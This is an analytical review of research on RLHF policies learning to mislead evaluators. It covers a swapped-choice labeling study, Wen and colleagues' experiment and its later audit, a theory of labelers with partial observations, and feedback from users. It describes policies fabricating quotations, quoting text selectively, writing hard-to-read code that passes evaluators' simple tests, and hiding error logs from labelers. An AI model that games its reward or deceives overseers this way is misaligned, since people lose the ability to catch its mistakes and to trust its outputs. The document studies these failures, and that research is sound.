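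Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name to the planet Venus. The page instead displayed a reply that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The written justifications give a more mixed picture:

| What the justification referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
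|---|---|---|
| said that the displayed reply was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| details of the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| details of the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people defended their original choice without objecting to the text on the screen. They may have remembered their reasons and skimmed the page. Only a fifth of cases showed clear signs that the person had adopted the swapped reply. Language models first sorted the cases, and Wu reports a manual check of the results.

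The reported margin of error for the 91%, from 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, because each person contributed four trials. All 18 objections came from eleven people. Twenty participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who didn't object to any of their own swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

The experiment measured whether people notice a false record of their choice, not whether 91% of labels are wrong. Ordinary labeling software records the choice when the labeler clicks, before anyone could swap it. A test of whether preferences are stable would show people the same pair again later and count how often they chose differently. Wu leaves that test to future work.

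Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, barely better than chance. Unstable preferences could explain this, but so could a difference between the question participants were asked and the ones the original labelers answered. The dataset mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, and Anthropic's researchers had found that a reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Someone asked only to pick the better reply might often choose the one a red-teamer had marked as more harmful.

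Wu used the reward models trained on swapped labels to estimate the damage that unreliable labels could do. In the smaller model, the average gap in score between winners and losers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in a model with 2 billion parameters. The usual measure of quality, the share of test pairs ranked correctly, hardly changed. With 10% of labels wrong, it fell by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, which a developer could easily miss.

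When labels become less consistent, a well-fitted reward model should produce smaller gaps between reward scores. Halving every gap would affect the optimal policy in the same way as doubling β, which a developer could reverse by weakening the KL penalty. Random errors matter less for assistants' habits than a shift that many labelers share.

Errors did more harm when they were concentrated on close decisions. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when Wu placed the same number of errors at random. Wu's test was harsher than ordinary indecision because a labeler who guessed on every close pair would reverse only about half of those labels. Wu's evidence that close decisions are easier to swap also comes from language models acting as judges, not from the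 50 people.

In a final test, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to select the best. The model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than random selection, although its own scores for the selected replies kept rising with the number of candidates. Wu evaluated the selections with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the result doesn't measure human approval.

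AI judges had the problem too. Nine of fifteen language models accepted a false statement about their earlier choice at most 1.5% of the time, but some of these relied on seeing the reasons they had written. Without those reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When a user insisted that the other reply was better, the median model agreed 91% of the time.

The human results also matter for finding out why labelers reward a behavior. Asking the 2019 labelers why they preferred copied summaries, for instance, might not have revealed the reason, since people can fluently explain choices they never made. A better method is to change one feature of an output, such as its length or its agreement with the user, and see whether the labelers' choices change.

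## 2024: an experiment on evaluators' false positives in question answering and code

In September 2024, Wen and colleagues published an experiment on whether training language models with a reward based on human judgments makes their mistakes harder for people to find. Evaluators accepted many more of the models' wrong answers after this training than before it, although the models had become no better at the tasks.

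People evaluated the policies' outputs only after training. For reading questions, the reward during training came from one of two reward models, both fitted to earlier human judgments. For programming problems, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and check its output. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later disputed the setup because the training code cut most reading passages short, and a corrected version of one setting did not show the same failure.

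In most earlier cases of a policy exploiting its reward, people could easily see that the outputs were bad. One summarizer had raised its ROUGE score by writing barely readable text. When models did mislead people, researchers had usually caused the deception deliberately. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told their model to deceive people in the human tests of their sycophancy study. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, which they call "U-sophistry" (the U stands for unintended).

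### Two tasks with known answers

The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset. Each question has four possible answers and a passage that averages about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which answer was correct. The researchers kept that answer and the most popular wrong one, so a policy that guessed at random would be right half the time. The policy had to choose an answer and write an argument for it.

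The programming problems came from the APPS dataset, which has 34 unit tests per problem on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder on solutions to 2,148 programming problems. They then trained the policies with PPO in three settings:

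| Setting | Reward during training | Human judgments behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| questions, task-specific | a reward model | 8,525 judgments of answers with arguments, made without a time limit |
| questions, general | a reward model | 38,716 comparisons of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena |
| code | passing the two simplest unit tests | none |

People or GPT-4 wrote the arguments used to train the task-specific reward model. The Chatbot Arena voters had compared replies to their own prompts. Neither group saw any output from the policies they helped to train.

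The researchers based the code reward on a pilot study of how students check programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers identified the two simplest tests for each problem by counting how many of the starting model's programs passed each test.

This reward resembled human judgment fairly closely. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and gold correctness. Two easy tests therefore predicted a student's verdict better than the full set of tests did.

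### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading questions, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and kept 35 after a practice round of 10 arguments. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For code, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, after removing those who were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT. This screening should have made the remaining evaluators harder to fool than the original group.

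Evaluators had three minutes per question and saw the passage, both options and the policy's argument. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could read only about a fifth of it in that time. For code, the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and had people evaluate both models' outputs. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output.

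Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval. A rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection, so it was right only when the output was wrong.

For reading questions, a correct evaluation paid $3 and any other paid $1.50. For code, pay also depended on confidence:

| Student's verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
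|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| unsure | $2 | $2 |

If a student's verdict is right with probability p, claiming full confidence earns 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming 75% earns 2 + 2p. Full confidence pays better whenever p is above 1/6, so it was the best choice even for a pure guess. The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as real probabilities. Still, the scheme rewarded correct verdicts and gave evaluators no reason to favor either model.

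### More approval, but not more correct answers

The human approval rate and the evaluation error rate both rose in all three settings. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs, correct or incorrect, that evaluators misjudged.

| | Questions, task-specific | Questions, general | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| change in human approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| evaluation error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
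| false positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| increase in false positive rate | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%. In the task-specific setting, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

In the task-specific setting, evaluators accept about 41 of every 100 wrong answers when the starting model writes the arguments and about 65 when the trained policy does. The paper's abstract reports this as an increase of 24.1%, but that figure is in percentage points. The relative increase in the false positive rate is 59%.

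These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Some wrong answers are easier to reject than others, and the models did not always get the same questions wrong, so this restriction keeps the questions the same for both. To get enough shared mistakes, Wen and colleagues sampled 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 that only one got right. For the other measures, they reweighted the judgments to correct for this sampling.

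The reported figures also allow a check that doesn't rely on shared mistakes. Let A be the approval rate, E the evaluation error rate and C the share of outputs that are correct. Then:

share of outputs that are wrong but accepted = (A + E − C) / 2

This works because A and E both include the wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. A also includes the correct outputs they accepted, and E includes the correct outputs they rejected. Subtracting C from A + E removes every correct output and leaves the wrong, accepted ones counted twice.

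With the general reward model, the share of wrong but accepted answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, so almost all of the 9.4-point gain in approval came from wrong answers. The table gives the same calculation for the other settings, assuming correctness didn't change in them. If it changed by two points, these figures would move by one point.

| Change, as a share of all outputs | Wrong but accepted | Correct and accepted |
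|---|---|---|
| questions, task-specific | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
| questions, general | +9.3 points | +0.1 points |
| code | +14.4 points | −0.1 points |

In the task-specific setting, evaluators seem to have accepted more wrong answers and fewer correct ones after the policy was trained. Its arguments apparently made it harder for them to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

About half of the answers and roughly two-thirds of the programs were wrong, so the false positive rate across all wrong outputs rose by about 17 points with the general reward model and 22 points in each of the other settings. The official figures, which count only shared mistakes, are 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 points, so that restriction did not create the effect.

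The exact sizes of the increases are less certain. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so each increase has a margin of error of around 13 points if the judgments are independent. The same starting model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in one question-answering setting and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the sets of shared mistakes differed.

### Effort and individual evaluators

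To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced these results, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher for the trained policy among 71% of evaluators in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and 90% for code. The average increases were statistically significant, though only just for code (p = 0.049), which ten students evaluated. If each student's error rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine of the ten rates would have risen only about 1% of the time.

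This check covers differences between people but not between training runs. Each setting compares the starting model with one trained policy, and another run might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

The students seem to have put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's programs as the other model's. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. For the reading questions, time spent is a poor measure of effort because evaluators used the full three minutes for both models.

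Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On reading questions, they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. The students mostly approved wrong programs with 75% confidence, even though claiming certainty would have paid more. The researchers suggest that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

The new evaluators approved of what the policies had learned, so the policies did more than exploit errors in the reward models. But the evaluators worked under different conditions from the people whose judgments trained those models. The judges behind the task-specific model had no time limit, and the Chatbot Arena voters had answered a different question. The original labelers might have rejected many of the same outputs if they had been given more time to judge them.

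Live labels would probably have helped only if the labelers had time to read the whole passage. With three minutes per question, they would probably have accepted most of these wrong answers, as the evaluators did.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

Both the starting model and the trained policy made up evidence, but evaluators found the policy's fabrications more convincing. In one science fiction story, a doctor examines an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. The correct explanation is that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models chose the other option, that his disguise was too good, and both invented a quotation in which the doctor calls Parks a fine, strapping specimen of a healthy human being.

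The starting model's version ended with the garbled sentence "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator decided the evidence didn't support the answer. In the trained policy's version, the doctor patted Parks on the back and told him he had nothing to worry about. The evaluator of that version wrote that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was. The two quotations made nearly the same point, but the second was better written.

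Some of the policy's evidence had little to do with its answer. One question was about how open-access publishing, which makes research free to read, would redirect funds. The policy wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It supported this with a long quotation estimating that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues describe the quotation as fabricated. A gain for the national economy does not show that publishers would earn more, but the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

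In another case, the policy argued that the Martians in a story were dirtier than people from Earth. Its evidence was an Earthman apologizing for being "a little smelly" because he had missed the bath required before entering the city. A rule that people must bathe before entering a city does not show that its inhabitants are dirty. The evaluator could have noticed this without reading the story, but called the evidence convincing.

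The policy also quoted real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a story, were robots or an alien race. The policy wrongly chose aliens and quoted the Belphins' own claim to come "from beyond the stars". The quotation was in the passage, so checking it would have made the argument look stronger.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent than the starting model's. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending another, which evaluators noticed. For example, when asked what an author thought of a survey of librarians, it chose the option that the survey showed librarians would keep their subscriptions, but then argued for the other option, that the survey was too abstract to be reliable. The trained policy chose the same wrong answer but defended it throughout.

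The evaluator agreed with the policy but gave the reason that the author found the survey too abstract. That reason supports the option the policy had rejected, so the evaluator may have approved the argument without following it closely.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their findings, and they don't report how common each kind of argument was. Different people judged the two versions of each question, so a difference between any two verdicts may be due to the people as much as the arguments.

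### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of a student's tests, usually three to five, even when they did worse on the full set of tests.

In one problem, the program must decide whether a list of 1s and −1s can be rearranged so that a chosen stretch adds up to zero. This is possible when the stretch has an even length and the list contains enough of each number to fill half of it. The starting model wrote a short helper function that looked only at the two ends of the stretch, and the student could see the mistake by reading it. The trained policy wrote one long block of nested loops with no helper function, so the student relied on tests, and the program passed them all. On the full set of tests, it passed 26.8%, while the starting model's program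 passed 58.3%.

Another problem was to determine whether two parallel lines can cover a set of points, with at least one point on each line. The trained policy's program output "yes" whenever there were exactly three points. That is wrong if the three points lie on one line, and a simple test would have revealed the error. None of the three tests the student wrote caught it.

The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure based on the number of separate paths through a program.

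The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In a problem about a bone hidden under one of several moving cups, the starting model's program contained this mistake, and the student spotted it quickly. The trained policy's program did not check whether the bone had fallen through a hole in the table until after the first swap, so it could miss a bone that started over a hole. This flaw was less obvious, and the program passed both of the student's tests.

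Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A simpler possibility is that it learned to write programs that handle simple inputs, without learning anything about people. The reward came from passing two easy tests, and the students also wrote easy tests, so such programs would tend to pass both sets.

The lower readability is harder to explain, because the reward didn't directly depend on it. It may have been a side effect of patching programs to handle simple cases, like the special rule for three points. The less readable code led students to rely less on reading it and more on running tests, which the policy's programs were good at passing.

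The code setting is weaker evidence about human labels than the two question settings because it used no reward model trained on people's choices. It shows what can happen when developers reward a policy for passing the same kind of quick check that people later use to judge it.

Automatic detection did not work well either. One method had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on these policies.

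### A control trained on gold correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with gold correctness as the reward. A policy received the reward only if it chose the correct option on a reading question or wrote a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged the outputs for a random 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness now improved, which suggests that the reinforcement learning code worked. Human approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. On code, the students also became more confident, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

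The researchers conclude that the original, imperfect rewards led the policies to exploit human weaknesses. The code results support this quite well, because both versions of the training rewarded programs for passing tests and differed mainly in whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all of them.

For reading questions, the control rewarded the correct choice but also stopped rewarding the argument, so the policy had no incentive to write more persuasively about any answer. Evaluators found its arguments unconvincing and often chose "unsure". Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, this alone would have kept the false positive rate down, even if evaluators had become no better at recognizing wrong answers. A closer comparison would have still rewarded good arguments, but as judged by people who had read the whole passage.

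## 2025 and 2026: the audit of that experiment and the authors' reply

Wen and colleagues called their training a standard RLHF pipeline, which is much of what makes their result interesting. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that this description is wrong. They had originally wanted to repeat the experiment with AI feedback instead of human feedback, and began by running the published code for the reading questions with the general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. During training the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original, but the policy's answers looked odd.

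The auditors posted their findings on LessWrong, a discussion site, on 1 December 2025, together with a reply from the original authors. A version without the reply appeared on the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The auditors accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when hired labelers supply the judgments.

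### The same letter every time

In several runs, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions, and this behavior was hard to remove. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

If A and B are correct about equally often, a policy that always picks one letter is right about half the time, close to the accuracy Wen and colleagues had measured.

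This doesn't invalidate their comparison of false positive rates. If the policies that people evaluated behaved the same way, the choice of answer carried almost no information before or after training, and the rise in false positives came from more convincing arguments. But a policy that has stopped choosing between answers can raise its reward only by arguing better, and Chandna and colleagues investigated why it had stopped.

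### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

The training code gave the policy at most the first 482 tokens of each story, although the stories average about 5,000. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but that limit is 8.5 times the one in the code. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

To see how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both answers, and asked whether the shortened story was enough to determine the correct answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Given the full story, GPT-4o chose the right answer 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so it could understand the stories, though this doesn't test its judgments of the shortened ones. The prompt was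 also strict, because a shortened story that made the right answer more likely but didn't settle it unambiguously counted as insufficient.

A policy that answered correctly whenever the opening settled the question and guessed otherwise would be right 11.4% + 88.6% / 2 = 55.7% of the time on the training questions and 56.8% of the time on the validation questions. The original policy started at about 52%, so reading more carefully could have improved its accuracy very little.

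In the original paper, correctness improved when Wen and colleagues made gold correctness the reward, which doesn't quite fit this account. The openings may contain more useful hints than GPT-4o's verdicts suggest, or that run may have used longer passages. The paper doesn't give the passage length for any run.

### Reward models that never saw the story

The reward models received even less information. Both scored the policy's answer and argument alongside the question and the two options, but without any of the story, so the same inputs get the same score whichever answer the story supports. A fabricated quotation therefore doesn't lower the policy's score if it reads well.

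The general reward model learned from people who could see what they were judging. The labels behind the task-specific model came from a debate study by Khan and colleagues. According to the original paper's first author, the reward model wasn't given the whole story because the judges in that study didn't have it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had a tool that marked which quotations matched the story and, in some conditions, a second debater who argued for the other answer. The reward model had neither when it scored the policy.

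| | What they could read of the story | Time |
|---|---|---|
| labelers behind the task-specific reward model | quotations, checked against the text | no limit |
| both reward models, when scoring the policy | nothing | – |
| the policy in training | the first 482 tokens | – |
| evaluators in the final test | all of it | 3 minutes |

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones, which they take as a sign of bugs rather than design. The only hint is in an appendix table, which lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader couldn't have worked out the setup from the table.

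### Shortened programming problems

The code task had a milder version of the same fault. The policy could read 384 tokens of each problem and write 384 tokens of program. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of each problem, checked whether it survived, and found that the limit truncated roughly 30% of the descriptions, though their summary gives 35%. Some of the dataset's own sample solutions were also too long to fit.

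They suggest two ways truncation could have made programs harder to check. A policy that risks running out of room may learn to write denser code, and one that is given only part of the problem may add special cases to cover what is missing. They did not retrain a policy to test either idea, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on code.

There are good reasons to agree with them on that. Saving space can't explain the long block of nested loops that fooled one student. More importantly, Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded only fully correct programs, and its false positive rate rose much less than the original run's. The control probably used the same token limits, in which case the limits can't explain the difference. The code result therefore still mostly holds after the audit.

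### The rerun with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new policy on the reading questions, again with a general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, and had the policy reason before answering instead of after. They also ran a version with the new model and prompts in which the policy again saw only the shortened story and the reward model saw no story.

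| | Original setup | Corrected setup | New model and prompts, truncation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy reads | the opening | the full story | the opening |
| reward model reads | no story | the full story | no story |
| accuracy after training | about 50% | 70 to 72% | near 50% |
| accuracy fell as reward rose | yes, slightly | no | no |

The corrected policy also stopped favoring one letter, and its answers became fairly evenly split between A and B.

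The post gives two starting accuracies for the corrected run, and the authors don't explain the difference. The training curves go from 36% to 70%, while a note comparing the run with the original gives 49% before training and 72% after. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so unfinished replies probably counted as wrong in the 36% figure. The post mentions that replies sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer, especially in the first 75 of 536 training steps. If finished replies were right half the time, a score of 36% would mean that 28% of replies were unfinished, and some of the climb from 36% would be the policy learning to finish. But a policy that finished every reply and guessed would score only 50%, so at least 20 points of the final accuracy came from choosing better.

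The comparison between the two Llama 3.1 runs is the strongest part of the audit. The runs differ only in whether the model has access to the story, and accuracy is about 20 points higher when it does.

The rerun is less informative about why accuracy fell in the original. In the run with truncation restored, the policy and the reward model were as badly informed as before, yet accuracy no longer fell, so either the new model or the new prompts had removed the decline. This contradicts the authors' summary, which attributes the reward hacking in the original entirely to the missing text. It also suggests that the decline was not robust. The original decline was less than 2 points, and accuracy could easily vary that much between runs.

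The new prompts differ from the old ones in more than the order of reasoning and answer. They also describe a quotation checker like the one in the debate study, tell the reward model not to trust quotations that fail the check, and ask it to decide whether the policy's answer is correct. Fabricated quotations were one of the main ways the original policy had misled people, so some of the improvement in the corrected run may depend on the checker as well as on access to the story. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days, and the authors say they couldn't afford to test the changes one at a time.

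They also define reward hacking as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. The original paper made a broader claim, that approval rises without a matching improvement in correctness. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% could still fit that claim. The run with truncation restored may have produced such a policy, but that depends on how convincing people would find its arguments, and no one showed them to people.

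### What the rerun leaves open about people

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study for any of their policies. They argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so a run without reward hacking gives little reason to expect misled evaluators. The argument is reasonable for the total number of misled judgments, but it doesn't settle how often evaluators are misled when the policy is wrong.

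In the original study, evaluators accepted about 47% of wrong answers before training and about 70% after. Suppose the corrected policy's remaining mistakes had become just as persuasive.

| Per 100 answers | Wrong | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| before training (49% correct) | 51 | 24 |
| after training (72% correct) | 28 | 20 |

People would accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, and accuracy would look much better, yet each mistake would be far harder to catch. The rerun can't rule this out, but it also gives no evidence that it happened.

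The audit retrained policies in only one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why the task-specific setting would avoid the same problems, since its reward model was not given the story either in training or when scoring the policy. This inference is reasonable given the setup, but they did not test it.

### The authors' reply

The original authors reply in the LessWrong version that the missing information was part of the design. They call the experiment a *model organism*, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study the flaw's effects. Here the flaw was weak supervision. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article before judging each answer, and that a reward model without the article simulates this. They cite earlier studies that also gave judges less information than the model they were judging.

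In their reply, the authors give a different reason for shortening the policy's stories. Truncation is common in popular training software, including the trlx library they used. They write that OpenAI or Anthropic may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies may not.

The auditors and the authors also disagree about whether the deception was unintended. The auditors think the setup belongs with the earlier studies that induced deception on purpose. The authors answer that they never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception explicitly. They argue that if a flawed reward were enough to make a result intentional, the results of every study that uses a human preference model or an automatic score such as ROUGE would be intentional too. They concede, though, that intentionality is a spectrum.

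The researchers have a point about intent. The reward models did not favor lies as such, and nothing in the training referred to the evaluators. But what their setup resembles matters more to the dispute than what they intended, and their reply is weaker on that point.

The argument about hurried people can be checked against the study's own human test, in which Wen and colleagues gave evaluators the full story. Evaluators could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes, but they could look for the scene the question was about or a sentence the argument claimed to quote. The reward models could do neither, so they simulated a labeler who never opens the story, a much weaker judge than one in a hurry.

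Truncation during training makes the human result more impressive in one respect. The policy learned its arguments against a judge that couldn't see the story, yet they still worked on people who could. The truncation can explain why the policy learned to argue instead of read, but it doesn't account for the evaluators' mistakes.

Labelers' limited time also doesn't explain why the policy sees so little of the text. A developer whose labelers are too busy to read a long document would still give it to the model. The reply's justification is cost, but a company that can't afford long texts could choose questions about short ones. The original abstract also presents the setup as standard RLHF, not as a model organism. The result is better described as showing what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

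### Labelers who see only part of what happened

A labeler with incomplete information can cause trouble even when the policy is fully informed. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out when this happens in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They had in mind assistants that browse the web or run software out of the user's sight, but the false grasp of 2017, in which the camera didn't show the gap between a robot's hand and an object, has the same structure.

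Let s stand for everything that happens in an episode and G(s) for how good it really is. The labeler sees only an observation O(s), and several different episodes can produce the same observation. After seeing it, the labeler believes with probability B(s′ | O(s)) that the episode was s′. The labeler's estimate is the average value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible episodes s′

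The labeler chooses between two episodes by the Bradley-Terry formula, using these estimates in place of the true values. An ordinary reward model fitted to enough such choices learns G_obs, up to a constant. Training then favors the policy with the highest average G_obs, regardless of its average G.

In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant first installs a graphics driver, which always works and earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The labeler sees only the log, and the assistant can add a short instruction that hides error messages from it. A hidden failure subtracts a further r because the user won't know about it.

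If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the driver or it failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability that the labeler gives to a hidden failure. With h = 0.5 and r = 1, the outcomes are:

| What happened with CUDA | What the log shows | True value | Labeler's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed | success | 11 | 11 |
| failed, error visible | an error | −4 | −4 |
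| failed, error hidden | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| not attempted | nothing | 1 | −2 |

The estimate for an empty log is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but to the labeler it looks better than an honest error message. If installation succeeds half the time, the three sensible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average | Labeler's average |
|---|---|---|
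| stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| try CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| try CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. The labeler overestimates it by 1.5 on average and would have been better off with visible errors.

Hiding pays whenever an empty log looks better than an error, which means 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, a labeler who sees an empty log has to be more than about 83% sure that it conceals a failure before training stops rewarding concealment. This threshold is lower when hidden failures are worse, falling to 50% at r = 5. Lang and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations, where a program made the labeler's choices.

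Making the labeler more suspicious doesn't always make training safer. Suppose CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the labeler is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but this leaves an empty log, so the labeler values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with visible errors is worth −2.5 on average, and the labeler values it accurately. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail over one that appears to have hidden a failure.

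Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that one or both must occur whenever training picks a suboptimal policy that looks better to the labeler than an optimal one. A policy's estimated value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The chosen policy has a higher estimated value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy. The labeler must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The result assumes that a given episode always produces the same observation.

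The theory applies whether or not the policy wants anyone to hold a false belief, but it requires the labeler's beliefs about the policy to remain inaccurate. If the assistant always attempts CUDA and hides its errors, an empty log always means a failure, and a labeler who knew this would set h to 1 and stop rewarding empty logs. Lang and colleagues show that the two values agree for a labeler who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Live labels could bring labelers closer to that ideal, but only if they eventually learn which empty logs concealed failures.

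Another possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm the labeler's beliefs. In simulations of four cases, this led to the truly best policy in all but the one worked through above, with h = 0.5. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error hiding was switched on, so the labeler's choices don't show how much they value each kind of success, and the algorithm can't recover values that would rule out hiding.

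### The combination no one has trained

In the reading task, the reward model's observation was the question, the options and the policy's reply. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge either accepts or rejects each answer, the average overestimation is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted. That share rose in the human study.

The theory fits the disputed experiment only in part, because Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees everything. The policy in the original experiment usually couldn't tell which answer was right, so it had no better-informed choice to give up for the sake of appearances. Arranging the runs by who had the story shows the gap:

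| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the full story |
|---|---|---|
| policy with the opening only | original experiment; rerun with truncation restored | not trained |
| policy with the full story | not trained | corrected rerun |

The authors defend their design by describing busy people who judge a model that has read more than they have. The closest match to that situation would be a policy that has the full story and a reward model that doesn't. The theory alone doesn't predict the result. If true answers are easier to argue for convincingly, the policy might learn to choose them even when the judge can't check them. But if a wrong answer with an invented quotation is just as convincing, accuracy would have no effect on the reward.

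*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a related result. A model trained to argue for answers to QuALITY questions without an opponent won the judge's vote 36% of the time before reinforcement from wins and losses and 50% afterward. However, the judge was another AI model, and the researchers suspect it marked down the early arguments partly because they differed from the human and GPT-4 arguments it had learned from.

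There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the human study with a stronger model, though one may exist. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more generally that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in AI models need stronger evidence before anyone relies on them for important safety decisions. For this experiment, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of how new evaluators judge the corrected policy's wrong answers and its starting model's wrong answers to the same questions.

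## 2025 and 2026: policies trained on feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues contrasted training on feedback from hired labelers with training on feedback from a product's own users. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described training a product on its users' feedback and the unwanted behavior that followed.

### How users differ from hired labelers

User feedback costs almost nothing to collect, and it concerns the questions people actually ask. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that labelers who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

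Labelers get instructions and usually compare two replies to the same message, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up has no instructions and usually sees one reply. The click may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that the user has finished. Nobody adds test questions to catch careless users, and people who ask a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble checking it. They also have a stake in the reply, which may be about their own marriage or business plan. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement spreads more when people judge replies to their own messages, which would apply to nearly all user feedback.

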